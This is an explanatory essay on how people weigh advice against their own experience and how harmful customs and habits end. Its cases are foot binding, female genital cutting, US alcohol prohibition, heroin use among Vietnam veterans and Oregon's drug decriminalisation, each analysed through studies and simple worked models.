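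People may learn from their own rewards when to copy others. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that one general process of reward learning can explain several strategies that researchers had treated as separate rules, such as copying the majority and copying successful people. If so, people who copy others may also be relying on their own experience, because they have been rewarded for copying before.

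### Differences between people and cultures

Averages hide large differences in how much individuals follow others. In one experiment that Morin and colleagues describe, 12 of 40 participants ignored the majority's choice and described themselves as non-conformists. Morgan and colleagues looked for distinct types but found a continuous range from people who copied readily to people who rarely did.

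Culture affects how much people copy, but people outside the West also copy too little. Western individualism, a popular explanation for the reluctance to copy, therefore can't fully account for it. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* partly supports that explanation, but only one of its three East Asian samples copied more than the British participants. In other experiments, people in Japan and China gave too little weight to others' opinions, sometimes less than Westerners did and sometimes not. Herders in one study used others' information more than farmers or city-dwellers did, but still less than they should have.

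### Advice that outlasts experience

In another group of experiments, researchers tell people what to do before they start. In 2009 Bradley Doll and colleagues asked participants to choose between symbols, each of which was correct only some of the time. They falsely told participants that one symbol was the most or least likely to be correct. Participants saw the result of each choice, but the false information continued to influence them.

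Older experiments with students show something similar when a rule stops being useful. Eliot Shimoff, Charles Catania and Byron Matthews (1981) had students press a key for points they could exchange for money. They told some to press slowly and trained others to do so by rewarding slower and slower presses. Later they dropped the requirement to press slowly, so faster pressing earned as much or more. The students who had learned from rewards usually sped up, while those who had been told to press slowly mostly kept doing so and therefore never found out that the requirement had changed.

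Advice can have a lasting effect even if people try all the options. Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, had 21 people choose 168 times from four decks of cards that produced gains and losses. Two decks were equally good and the other two were equally bad. Beforehand, each person received a recommendation from someone who had already played and whose pay depended partly on how well the recipient did. People chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and the deck with the same payoffs 21.5% of the time. The preference lasted to the end of the experiment.

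This preference did not reduce their winnings, since the identical deck paid the same. Bad advice could reduce winnings, but only five people received it. Those five chose the good decks less often than the others did in the first half, but the gap shrank in the second half and was no longer statistically significant. Five people are too few to show whether the gap would have disappeared.

### A learning rule with and without advice

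Biele and colleagues compared several models of how advice might work. In the standard model of reward learning, a person keeps an estimate *q* of what each deck is worth and updates it after choosing that deck:

*q*(new) = *q* + *α*(*r* − *q*)

Here *r* is the result, and *α* is the learning rate, the fraction by which the estimate moves towards it. Advice could simply give the recommended deck a higher starting value of *q*. Or it could add a bonus *b* to every result from that deck, good or bad:

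*q*(new) = *q* + *α*(*r* + *b* − *q*)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and the recommended deck wins 10 points half the time and loses 5 the other half. Without advice, a win on the first choice raises the estimate from 0 to 0.2 × 10, or 2. With a bonus of 4, the same win counts as 14 and raises it to 2.8. A loss of 5 then counts as a loss of only 1. The table continues the calculation and compares the bonus with a head start of 4 points:

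| Choice | Result | No advice | Head start of 4 | Bonus of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | +10 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | +10 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Average in the long run | +2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The head start loses a fifth of its remaining effect with each choice, and after 20 choices only 0.05 of a point is left. The bonus has little effect at first but approaches its full 4 points and stays there. The steady preference that Biele and colleagues observed fits the bonus better. They judged the bonus model about 40 times as likely as a model in which advice had no effect. A model with both a bonus and a head start did about as well as the bonus model. In brain scans, two reward-related areas also responded more strongly after people followed the advice, even when they lost.

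In the long run, someone will prefer the recommended deck to a better-paying one only if the bonus is larger than the difference in payoffs. For example, if the recommended deck really averages 2.5 points but the bonus makes them value it at 6.5, they will go on preferring it to a deck that averages 5, but not to one that averages 8.

Still, simulated learners with the bonus usually earned more than those with a head start, even when half of the advice was bad. After bad advice, a head start keeps people from trying better decks until it wears off, and after good advice it soon stops helping. Learners with the bonus earned less only when the decks were hard to tell apart and the bonus was large enough to make a bad deck look better than a good one.

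Doll and colleagues favoured a slightly different explanation, in which people exaggerate results that agree with an instruction and discount those that don't. This can have much the same effect as a bonus. If a person learns from the recommended deck's wins at a rate of 0.3 and from its losses at 0.1, they will come to value it at about 6.3, close to the 6.5 in the table. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) found a similar bias in favour of options that people had chosen themselves, without any advice. So the same bias can lead people to keep following advice despite their own experience in one experiment, and to keep to their own first choice despite other people's evidence in another.

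### Why the results differ

Part of the contradiction comes from how researchers measure influence. The studies that find too little copying compare people with someone who uses the information as well as possible. Biele and colleagues compared the recommended deck with an identical one, so any preference counted as an effect of advice. A person who moves 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate is influenced by the advice but still uses it too little. This difference in measurement doesn't explain Doll's results, because his participants followed false information.

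The source of the information probably matters more. A stranger in the urn game may have guessed carelessly, whereas the card players knew that their adviser had experience and a reason to be honest. *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making* (Meshi, Biele and colleagues, 2012) found that people valued an expert's advice more than a novice's. Morin and colleagues note that in a game similar to the urn game, people were more likely to follow a previous player's advice than to imitate what that player did. In *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (2016), participants fully adjusted how much they copied others according to whether those people faced the same problem.

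Other people's choices are only evidence about what is best, but a rule can give people a reason to comply even when they think the others are wrong. *Neural substrates of norm compliance in perceptual decisions* (2018) had 59 people judge the movement of dots on a screen. Seeing others' answers improved their accuracy by 4.7 percentage points when no norm applied. When the norm was to give the same answer as the others, the improvement disappeared because people copied too many of their mistakes. Outside the laboratory, other people's expectations can add to the pressure to comply.

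Morgan and colleagues showed some participants the others' choices before giving them their own evidence, and the order made no difference. This counts against timing as another explanation, which seemed plausible because advice usually comes before any experience. But the participants made a series of separate judgements, and order could matter more when people build up an estimate over many trials.

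How well experience corrects bad advice depends on how clear the feedback is. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Galizio, people turned a handle to avoid losing money, and some of his instructions about how often to turn it were wrong. They followed the wrong instructions until doing so lost them money. Similarly, a commuter who tries a colleague's "quicker" route will find out within a week if it takes twenty minutes longer. But if it takes two minutes longer and traffic varies the trip by ten, they may keep using it for years.

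## Finding what keeps a harmful custom going and what ends it: foot binding and genital cutting

For centuries most Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, which left the girls partly crippled, and many families in Africa, the Middle East and Asia still have their daughters' genitals cut. These customs override a child's aversion to pain and a parent's reluctance to hurt her. A mother who doubts that the custom is necessary can't compare how the same daughter would fare with and without it. Foot binding lasted about nine hundred years and then disappeared within a few decades, while genital cutting has declined slowly. Researchers disagree about what kept foot binding going, and we can test their explanations against the way it ended.

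### Foot binding in China

Whoever bound a girl's feet, usually her mother, bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. The ideal foot was about four inches long. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) describes six to ten years of extreme pain, with a risk of ulcers, gangrene and paralysis. It cites a hard-to-check estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died. In a later survey of elderly women, 24% of those with bound feet remembered an infection, but the survey could not include girls who had died of one.

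Foot binding seems to have begun among palace dancers in the tenth century. It spread from the court to the upper classes and then to ordinary families. By 1835 between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the area, and the exceptions were mostly poor women whose families needed them for heavy work. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish binding in 1665 and 1847.

Binding began to disappear from the large cities between 1900 and 1911. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. These figures make sense only if they describe the girls growing up at each date, because many older women still had bound feet.

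### How families can trap each other

Mackie thinks foot binding was a convention, meaning a practice that each family follows because the others do. Parents believed that nobody respectable would marry a woman with natural feet, so even those who thought binding was useless could not stop alone without risking their daughter's chance of a respectable marriage.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, reduce this argument to two numbers. A successful marriage is worth *b* to a family, and the harmful practice costs it *c*. Families meet at random, and their children marry only if both families follow the same practice. If a share *x* of families bind, a family that binds can expect *bx* − *c*, and one that doesn't can expect *b*(1 − *x*). The two are equal when:

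*x* = (*b* + *c*) / 2*b*

Suppose that a marriage is worth 10 and binding costs 4. The tipping share is then 14/20, or 70%:

| Share of families that bind | Value to a family that binds | Value to a family that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 |
| 0% | −4 | 10 |

Every family would be better off if nobody bound girls' feet, but a family that stops alone gets nothing. If slightly more than 30% of families stop together, the rest gain by stopping too, and the custom collapses.

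Mackie credits reformers with finding a way for families to stop together. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered because it provided husbands for the daughters. Families who marry among themselves can give up the custom even if they make up far less than 30% of all families, although their children have fewer partners to choose from. Reformers also publicised the harm, which makes the tipping point easier to reach. If families come to rate the harm at 6 instead of 4, the tipping share rises to 80%, so only a fifth of them need to stop.

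The model explains why people might keep up a custom they dislike, and some clearly do. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, cited by Mackie, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish genital cutting, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. The researcher, Raqiya Abdalla, wrote, "No one dares to be the first to abandon it." General modernisation fits the end of foot binding less well. Binding had largely disappeared from Chinese cities by 1938, but in a survey of city-dwellers, parents had still chosen the partner in 54% of marriages between 1900 and 1938.

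Whether the pledges ended the custom is less clear. The largest Chinese society had 300,000 members in a country of about 400 million. The anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed women about binding and found that hardly any had received direct propaganda against it. Mackie replied that the societies may have influenced villagers through the urban elite. That is possible, but it makes his explanation harder to test.

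### The value of girls' handwork

Gates and Laurel Bossen offered a different explanation in their 2017 book *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, which draws on interviews with about 1,800 elderly village women. Chinese girls spun thread, wove cloth and made other goods at home. Bossen and Gates argue that binding kept young girls sitting at this work, and that the custom ended when factory thread and cloth made the work worthless. If they are right, a village could give up binding without any pledge or law once cheap cloth reached its market.

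Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, tested the link with data, partly from the same interviews, on about 7,500 women born before 1943 in 30 inland counties. Of these women, 57% had had their feet bound at some time. Among girls from the same county, born in the same year and with similar family wealth, the odds of binding were about 1.6 times as high for those who made goods for sale or exchange, both in Sichuan province and in the 11 other provinces.

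The difference is smaller than it may sound. If 88% of girls without such work have bound feet, their odds are 7.3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.65, the more exact figure for Sichuan, gives 12 to 1, or 92%, for girls who do the work. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips calculate that handwork for sale made a typical girl 1.05 times as likely to have bound feet in Sichuan and 1.24 times as likely elsewhere. Outside Sichuan, the link failed a stricter statistical check, which put the odds ratio between 1.0 and 2.4.

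Being born three years later in Sichuan, or two years later elsewhere, lowered a girl's odds of binding by more than handwork raised them. So differences in handwork between girls explain little, and the main thing to explain is the steep decline over time. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips attribute the decline to railways, dredged rivers and better roads, which brought factory goods to one rural market after another. This fits the fact that binding ended at different times in different places. However, they inferred this explanation from transport history and the memories of traders and elderly women, and did not test whether binding fell in each county when factory goods arrived.

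Other details make it doubtful that parents bound girls' feet to keep them at work. Binding began at about age five on average, but girls learned to spin at about eleven. Girls with bound feet spun the same amount per day as other girls. Binding may also have led to the handwork, if parents gave sedentary work to daughters whose feet were already bound. Defenders of the labour explanation can answer that younger girls did simpler tasks before they learned to spin.

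The survey offers little evidence that laws ended binding in the villages. Two-thirds of the women who answered the question about bans had heard of one as girls, and they were as likely to have had bound feet as those who had not. Many women took off the bindings to avoid a fine and put them back on when the danger had passed.

Brown and her colleagues had also found that, for most women in the early twentieth century, bound feet made no significant difference to their chances of marrying or of marrying into a richer family. Mackie's model requires that women with natural feet have trouble finding husbands while the custom is widespread, but it also predicts that they will find husbands once many families have stopped. The women in the study grew up while the custom was collapsing, so the finding is compatible with the model.

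Mackie and Gates agree that wherever binding ended, it ended quickly. In Mackie's model this happens because families follow each other, and in the labour explanation because cheap cloth reaches every family in a market at about the same time. To tell the two apart, researchers would need places where reformers campaigned but handwork kept its value, and places where factory cloth arrived but reformers didn't. Both could also be right, since cheap thread might have led enough families to stop binding that the others followed for the sake of their daughters' marriages.

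### Marriage competition and fashion

Mackie traces the rise of foot binding to emperors and rich men who kept many wives and concubines. Bound feet made it harder for these women to meet other men, and families lower down copied the practice so their daughters could marry into a higher rank. Fan and Wu, in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, instead connect its rise to the exams for government office. From the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) onwards, men from any family could move up in society by passing these exams, but women could do so only by marrying. Families therefore had more to gain from making a daughter attractive to a successful man.

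Each county had a quota of men who could pass the entry-level exam. Fan and Wu estimate that a quota one standard deviation larger, roughly a typical difference between counties, raised the share of women with bound feet by 17 percentage points. They also estimate that a similar increase in the land's suitability for rice relative to wheat lowered the share by 5.7 points, since rice needs more field labour from women. So marriage prospects seem to have encouraged binding, as Mackie assumes, while the loss of farm labour discouraged it. China abolished the exams in 1905, and if this theory is right, binding should have declined soon afterwards. It did in the cities, but so much else changed in those years that the timing is weak evidence.

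In a 2019 book, the anthropologist John Shepherd treats foot binding as a fashion that families followed for status. A fashion can end without pledges or cheap cloth if high-status people give it up and others copy them. The inland survey partly fits this account. Village families with land, a house and animals were more likely to bind their daughters' feet than poorer ones, but educated families were less likely to. Education was rare in the countryside and more common in cities, so educated families may have dropped the fashion while prosperous farmers still followed it.

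### What the ban did in Taiwan

Japan took over Taiwan in 1895 and banned foot binding there in 1915. By one report, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% by 1920. Mothers who stop binding their daughters' feet can't lower the rate among adults that fast, so this drop may not be the sudden collapse that Mackie's model predicts, though it looks like one.

Suppose two-fifths of the adult women in 1920 had grown up since 1905, and none of them had bound feet. If the older women had kept their bindings on, the overall rate would still have been about 41% (three-fifths of 68%). For it to reach 11%, nearly three-quarters of the older women with bound feet must have taken their bindings off.

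If the reported figures are right, they mainly measure unbinding, which a government can enforce. The colonial authorities enforced it through neighbourhood groups whose members were responsible for each other's offences. The ban is therefore a plausible cause of much of the fall among adults, but that doesn't explain why mothers stopped binding their daughters' feet. To find out, we would need the rate among girls of about seven just before and just after 1915. If it was already low before the ban, reform societies, schools or fashion were probably the main reasons mothers stopped. The figures also depend on who was counted, because women of Taiwan's Hakka minority rarely bound their feet and leaving them out raises the starting rate.

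### Genital cutting in Sudan

Female genital cutting is the removal or injury of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. The most severe common form is infibulation, in which the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound so that only a small opening remains. It can cause infection, infertility and dangerous births. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had been cut, about 30 million more than it estimated in 2016, partly because populations are growing quickly where cutting is common. *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* reports that 87% of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49 have been cut, with a modest decline among the young.

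Mackie argued in 1996 that genital cutting was the same kind of convention as foot binding, and that pledges could end it just as quickly. Development agencies adopted the idea. They persuaded families in a community one by one, then held a festival where these families publicly pledged to stop. If enough families took part, the others were supposed to follow.

In a 2015 paper in Science, Efferson and colleagues tested the model's prediction that nearly all the families in a community should cut their daughters or nearly none should, because a mixture of practices is unstable. They studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might lie about cutting, so doctors asked the girls during a routine medical exam, and photographers took pictures of their feet to look for traces of henna. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when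 she is cut and at almost no other time in her childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks.

Only one community had a cutting rate of 100%, and none had a rate of zero. The rest were spread in between, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that don't. A community might contain two groups that each marry among themselves, so the researchers also tested the attitudes of 2,260 adults. They measured how quickly people associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with good and bad words. Two opposed norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one.

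Some girls may have been too young to have been cut yet. Families in Gezira usually have their daughters cut by the summer before school starts, but any who wait longer would make a community look more mixed than it is. Another possible reply is that these communities were partway through a change. But in the model, communities pass through the middle quickly, so it would be surprising to find 44 out of 45 there at once.

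A more convincing reply is that families differ. Suppose that 40% of families would cut their daughters regardless of what their neighbours did, perhaps because they think their religion requires it, and that 25% would never cut. The remaining 35% do whatever is better for their children's marriages, which, with the same tipping share as before, means cutting only if more than 70% of families do. If they cut, the overall rate is 75%, so they continue. If they stop, the rate is 40% and they have no reason to start again. The rate in such a community never comes close to zero or 100%, even though about a third of its families decide entirely by what others do. Communities with different proportions of each type could produce the smooth spread of rates in Gezira.

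This keeps the idea that families influence each other but gives up the promise of a quick end. In the example, a declaration by just over 5% of families could bring the rate down from 75% to 40%, but no further. A declaration could also achieve nothing. In a University of Zurich report on the study, Sonja Vogt warned that declarations may simply gather families who were already inclined to stop. Efferson told Dewedar, a journalist, that the study tested no interventions, so it can't show that declarations fail. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* describes the success of declarations as mixed.

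Later research has added to marriage other motives for cutting. *The role of older women in contesting norms* mentions ethnic identity, religion, modesty, hygiene and the passage to adulthood. An experiment with films suggests that private values and marriage prospects both matter. In *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr report showing four versions of a 90-minute drama about a Sudanese family in 122 communities. In one version the characters argued about health, religion and femininity, in another about marriage prospects, and in a third about both. The fourth left out cutting. A week later, only the version with both arguments had a clear effect on attitudes towards uncut girls. The effect was small, about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer families went on to cut their daughters.

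### A milder form in Somalia

Families can also give up part of a custom. In Somalia, 98% of women aged 15 to 49 have undergone cutting. Nearly all those cut in the 1970s and 1980s had infibulation, which Somalis call Pharaonic. In the early 1990s families began switching to a less severe form called Sunna, which is now much more common among girls than infibulation. Religious leaders helped by condemning infibulation as un-Islamic while approving of Sunna.

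Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2021) ask in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* whether switching to a milder form of cutting leads to no cutting at all. In their model, a family moves from one practice to another if the benefit to the girl is greater than the disapproval it expects from neighbours. The milder form works as a stepping stone only if this is true both of the move to the milder form and of the move from there to no cutting. If it isn't true of the first move, the milder form never catches on, and if it isn't true of only the second, people stop at the milder form.

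Their survey of 4,130 people in 141 Somali communities suggests that the moves are very different:

| | From Pharaonic to Sunna | From Sunna to no cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Women reporting health complications | 63% before, 12% after | 12% before, none after |
| Respondents who think parents would be unhappy if their son married a girl with the milder option | 42% | 46% |

Switching to Sunna avoids most of the complications, so giving up cutting altogether brings a much smaller further benefit but draws about as much disapproval. Parents see even less benefit, since only 6% of respondents thought Sunna led to any complications. The percentages measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they help explain why families might stop at Sunna. Among mothers of the youngest girls, 15% to 20% said they did not intend to have their daughters cut, compared with almost none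 in earlier generations.

The 2021 version left open whether Sunna was a stepping stone to ending cutting in some communities. According to a summary by Duarte, the final version, *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (2025), found no robust evidence that Sunna leads people to stop cutting, and concluded that Sunna will probably persist unless something else changes. Fewer girls now suffer the worst injuries, but the success of this milder form may have removed the most persuasive argument for stopping altogether.

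### Sudden and slow abandonment

A custom is likely to end suddenly if people follow it mainly because others do, or if its benefit disappears for everyone at once. It is likely to end slowly if many people value it for its own sake, because reformers have to persuade them family by family. A milder version that people find tolerable can also delay the end. Foot binding had a milder version, which broke the toes but not the arch. There is no good evidence on whether it helped end the custom or prolonged it.

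Visibility probably matters too. People could see that a neighbour's daughter had natural feet, and later that she had married, but they can't see whether a girl has been cut, so a village may not notice that many families have stopped. Mackie therefore expected public pledges to be even more important for ending cutting than for ending binding. News of marriages can also make a change visible. After families in one village on the Nile in northern Sudan switched from infibulation to a milder form around 1969, a group of infibulated women remained unmarried while their younger sisters and cousins found husbands.

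National figures can make a series of sudden local changes look slow. If the share of girls bound or cut fell from 90% to zero within five years in each of 20 counties, but the declines started at different times over four decades, the national rate would fall by only about two percentage points a year. Researchers therefore need local rates among girls who have just reached the usual age for the custom, because a rate for all women also counts those who were bound or cut half a century ago.

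The cause of a change also affects how long it lasts. Chinese women who took off their bindings because of a fine could put them back on when the inspector left. In Mackie's model, once a whole village has stopped binding, parents have a reason not to start again, because a daughter with bound feet would no longer find a husband.

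## Estimating how far a law suppresses a learned reward: alcohol and drug prohibition

Drinking and drug use are harder for a law to end than foot-binding, which gave girls no pleasure to miss, because people who use alcohol and drugs have learned from experience that they feel good, even if the first taste was unpleasant, as with chili. A ban also makes the habit harder to measure, since illegal bars don't report their sales and drinkers have a reason to lie. Estimates of the effect of alcohol prohibition on drinking in the United States range from a large fall to none, and much of the disagreement is about measurement.

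### Measuring drinking without sales figures

National Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. Researchers infer how much people drank in those years from the consequences: deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), deaths that doctors attributed to alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness.

Cirrhosis deaths fall soon after heavy drinkers stop, because their livers partly recover, but it can be years or decades before people who take up heavy drinking die of it. So if a ban works for two years and then fails, the death rate can stay low long after drinking has returned to its earlier level.

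Psychosis admissions also lag behind drinking, and they depend on how many beds hospitals have and whether families will admit that a relative drinks. Alcoholism deaths could rise even when drinking didn't, because bootleg liquor was sometimes poisonous. Arrests respond fastest, but they depend on policing as well as drunkenness. If half as many people are drunk in the street and the police are twice as likely to arrest each of them, the number of arrests stays the same.

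Miron and Zwiebel (1991) combined these statistics in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* and estimated that drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. It hardly changed immediately after repeal and returned to roughly its old level over the following decade.

These figures compare drinking before and after the ban, so they don't separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. According to American Heritage, the death rate from cirrhosis halved between 1907 and 1920, from 14.8 to 7.1 per 100,000 people, and stayed at or below 7.5 for the rest of the decade. Nearly all of that fall came too early for the national ban to have caused it. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that earlier state bans had made little difference to cirrhosis, and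 estimated that the national ban reduced it by about 10% to 20%. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it.

### A more favourable view of Prohibition

The historian Jack Blocker argued in 2006 that Prohibition reduced drinking and that the reduction outlasted the law. His essay, reprinted in Skeptic magazine as *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, compares tax records from before and after the ban. Americans of drinking age consumed an average of 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol a year at the pre-Prohibition peak and 1.2 gallons just after repeal. The average was about 2 gallons in the 1950s and didn't pass the old peak until the early 1970s. In 1939, 42% of Americans polled said they did not drink at all, and in 1960 the figure was still 38%.

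Blocker is right to look at what people did after repeal, but the first years are poor evidence because the Depression had left people with little money and tax records miss illegal liquor. The 1950s were prosperous, so the lower figure for that decade is more persuasive. But the peak of 2.6 gallons was the highest level since the Civil War. Blocker reports that consumption grew by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, which implies that Americans drank about 2 gallons in 1900, the same as in the 1950s. Drinking in the 1950s may therefore have been a return to an older level. We can't settle this with the polls either, because there was no comparable poll before 1920.

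Support for the ban is also weak evidence that people had internalised a norm against drinking. The law closed all 1,300 breweries that made full-strength beer, but it let people keep alcohol at home for themselves and their guests. Many voters who wanted to stop other people from drinking kept drinking themselves. As late as 1928, voters elected a president who supported the ban. Blocker attributes its repeal mainly to the Depression, when voters wanted the jobs and tax revenue that legal alcohol would bring.

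### Deaths after repeal

Repeal let some states and counties stay dry, so researchers can compare places as well as years. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021) made this comparison for 1933 to 1939 in *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*. Infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in dry counties next to them. The economists estimate that repeal may have caused about 27,000 infant deaths.

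If infant deaths rose because pregnant women drank more, the rise in the dry neighbouring counties is more revealing, because the law there still banned alcohol but residents could now buy it across the county line. Some of them had apparently been abstaining because alcohol was scarce or expensive, not because they thought drinking was wrong. However, infant deaths are only an indirect sign of drinking, and counties that voted to allow alcohol may have been changing in other ways.

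In *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, the same economists found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6% in cities that allowed alcohol again. This category includes accidental poisoning, and they connect the drop to the end of contaminated liquor. An earlier version of the study also reported a 14.7% fall in homicide, but the summary of the later version omits this result, so it is safer not to rely on it. A ban can evidently reduce drinking while making each drink more dangerous, so total deaths are a poor measure of how much people drink.

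### How much price can explain

VoxEU's *Legalise it* compares Prohibition to a large tax, which mainly made alcohol more expensive. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes such bans, reports in *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%. Smugglers preferred spirits because they are less bulky and easier to hide. Cato and Blocker agree that people switched from beer to spirits, but Cato says consumption of spirits rose above its earlier level, while Blocker says it never returned to that level.

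The rise in price alone could account for Miron and Zwiebel's later estimate. If people drink a fifth less each time the price doubles, which is a weak response, then raising the price to 3.7 times its old level would cut drinking to about 66% of what it was, without anyone wanting a drink any less.

Miron suggests several reasons why the ban might have had little effect. Drinkers may not have cared much about price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as a forbidden pleasure. He finds some support for a third explanation, that alcohol did not become much more expensive because bootleggers paid no taxes and ignored regulations. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the prices Cato reports, so better records of what drinkers paid would settle part of the dispute.

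### Religious abstention

Islam forbids alcohol, and many Muslims have never tried it. The World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean Region covers 22 mostly Muslim countries and territories from Morocco to Pakistan. Nearly 95% of people there aged 15 or over had never drunk alcohol in 2016, according to Statista's *Distribution of current alcohol drinkers, former drinkers, and lifetime abstainers worldwide*.

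These people never had the chance to acquire a liking for alcohol, so they had none to overcome. American prohibitionists had hoped for something similar, expecting existing drinkers to die off while a new generation grew up sober. But the ban lasted less than fourteen years, and by the end of the 1920s novels and films were making drinking look glamorous to students.

The 95% is probably too high. The organisation relies on surveys, as Our World in Data (2026) explains, and people may deny drinking if it is shameful or illegal. Sales records would miss them too, since even worldwide about 21% of alcohol goes unrecorded, according to the WHO report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Prevalence and Per Capita Consumption of Alcohol Use Worldwide*. *Alcohol use, alcohol use disorder and heavy episodic drinking*, a review of studies from the region by Rostam-Abadi, Gholami and colleagues, estimated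 that 6.2% of people had drunk in the past year, about twice the WHO's 2.9% for 2016. They suggest that drinking may be increasing, but different survey methods could also explain the gap. Still, only enormous under-reporting would change the basic result. If only one in five people who had ever drunk admitted it, about 75% of people would still be lifetime abstainers.

The law explains some of this abstention, since countries such as Saudi Arabia and Kuwait ban alcohol. But Egypt, which has about a seventh of the region's people, allows licensed shops and bars to sell it. Even if everyone in the region who had ever drunk were Egyptian, they would make up only a little over a third of Egyptians. So if the regional figure is roughly right, most Egyptians have never drunk, although they could buy alcohol legally. They may not all have internalised the norm, since some may be unable to afford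 alcohol and others may be afraid of what their families would think.

### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

A change of setting can also weaken a habit that people have already learned. In 1971 the American government feared that thousands of soldiers would come home from Vietnam addicted to heroin. The army began testing their urine before they left, and kept anyone who tested positive for about two more weeks to get off the drug. The researcher Lee Robins then studied a random sample of 450 men who returned that September and a similar number who had tested positive. Her team interviewed them 8 to 12 months after their return, reached 95% of them, and took urine samples to check their answers. Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, summarise the results:

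| | Share of all veterans |
|---|---|
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had opiate withdrawal symptoms in Vietnam for at least two days | About 20% |
| Used heroin in the 8 to 12 months after return | 10% |
| Became addicted again in that time | Just under 1% |
| Were addicted at some point in the first three years after return | 5% |

About a fifth of the men had been addicted in Vietnam, so the 1% who became addicted again were roughly one in twenty of those who could have relapsed. Up to about 30% of the veterans who had used heroin in Vietnam used it again, compared with more than 90% of American heroin patients within a year of treatment. People often compare the patients' figure with the veterans' rate of renewed addiction instead, which overstates the difference because the patients' figure counts any use.

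The two groups also differed from the start. Most of the soldiers had smoked heroin, less than daily and for under a year, and only 9% of the opiate users had mainly injected. Patients in treatment tend to be people who could not stop on their own. The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients.

Most veterans said heroin was easy to find at home. But it was less than 10% pure, compared with 90% in Vietnam, and cost $20 a bag, while a day's supply of pure heroin in Vietnam had cost about $6. Injecting is the most efficient way to use weak, expensive heroin, and most of the men had avoided injecting even in Vietnam. They also said they stayed away from heroin because of the disapproval of family and friends and the fear of addiction, illness and arrest. All these things changed at once when the men came home, so we can't tell from the study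 how much each of them mattered.

After returning home, the men went on using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at about the same rate as in Vietnam, so neither leaving the war nor the drugs being illegal was enough to make them stop. The share who drank heavily had fallen from one in four before service to one in six in Vietnam, where the army allowed enlisted men only beer. Three years after their return, more than a third had serious alcohol problems, which were especially common among those who had used heroin. Some of them had probably replaced heroin with alcohol because it was easier to get.

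### Oregon's decriminalisation and its reversal

In February 2021 Oregon decriminalized the possession of drugs for personal use, after voters approved Measure 110. Fatal overdoses rose by about half that year. The state made possession a crime again in September 2024.

The law's effect is hard to separate from the spread of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, found that fentanyl took over a large part of Oregon's drug market in the first half of 2021, around when the law took effect. They report that an earlier study by Spencer, which did not account for fentanyl, attributed 182 extra deaths in 2021 to the law. They also found an increase when they left fentanyl out, but it disappeared when they adjusted for the share of police drug samples that contained fentanyl.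 Their estimate for 2021 and 2022 ranges from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more, so it does not rule out a moderate harm.

Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, object to this adjustment because decriminalisation can change fentanyl's share of the drug samples that police send to laboratories. Suppose police send 1,000 samples and 100 contain fentanyl. If they then stop arresting people for possession, samples of other drugs might fall from 900 to 400. Fentanyl's share would double from 10% to 20%, even with no more fentanyl in circulation. In the model that Zoorob and colleagues used, a rise of ten percentage points corresponds to 1.6 more deaths per 100,000 people every six months, which is nearly the whole increase of 1.83 that they found before adjusting for fentanyl.

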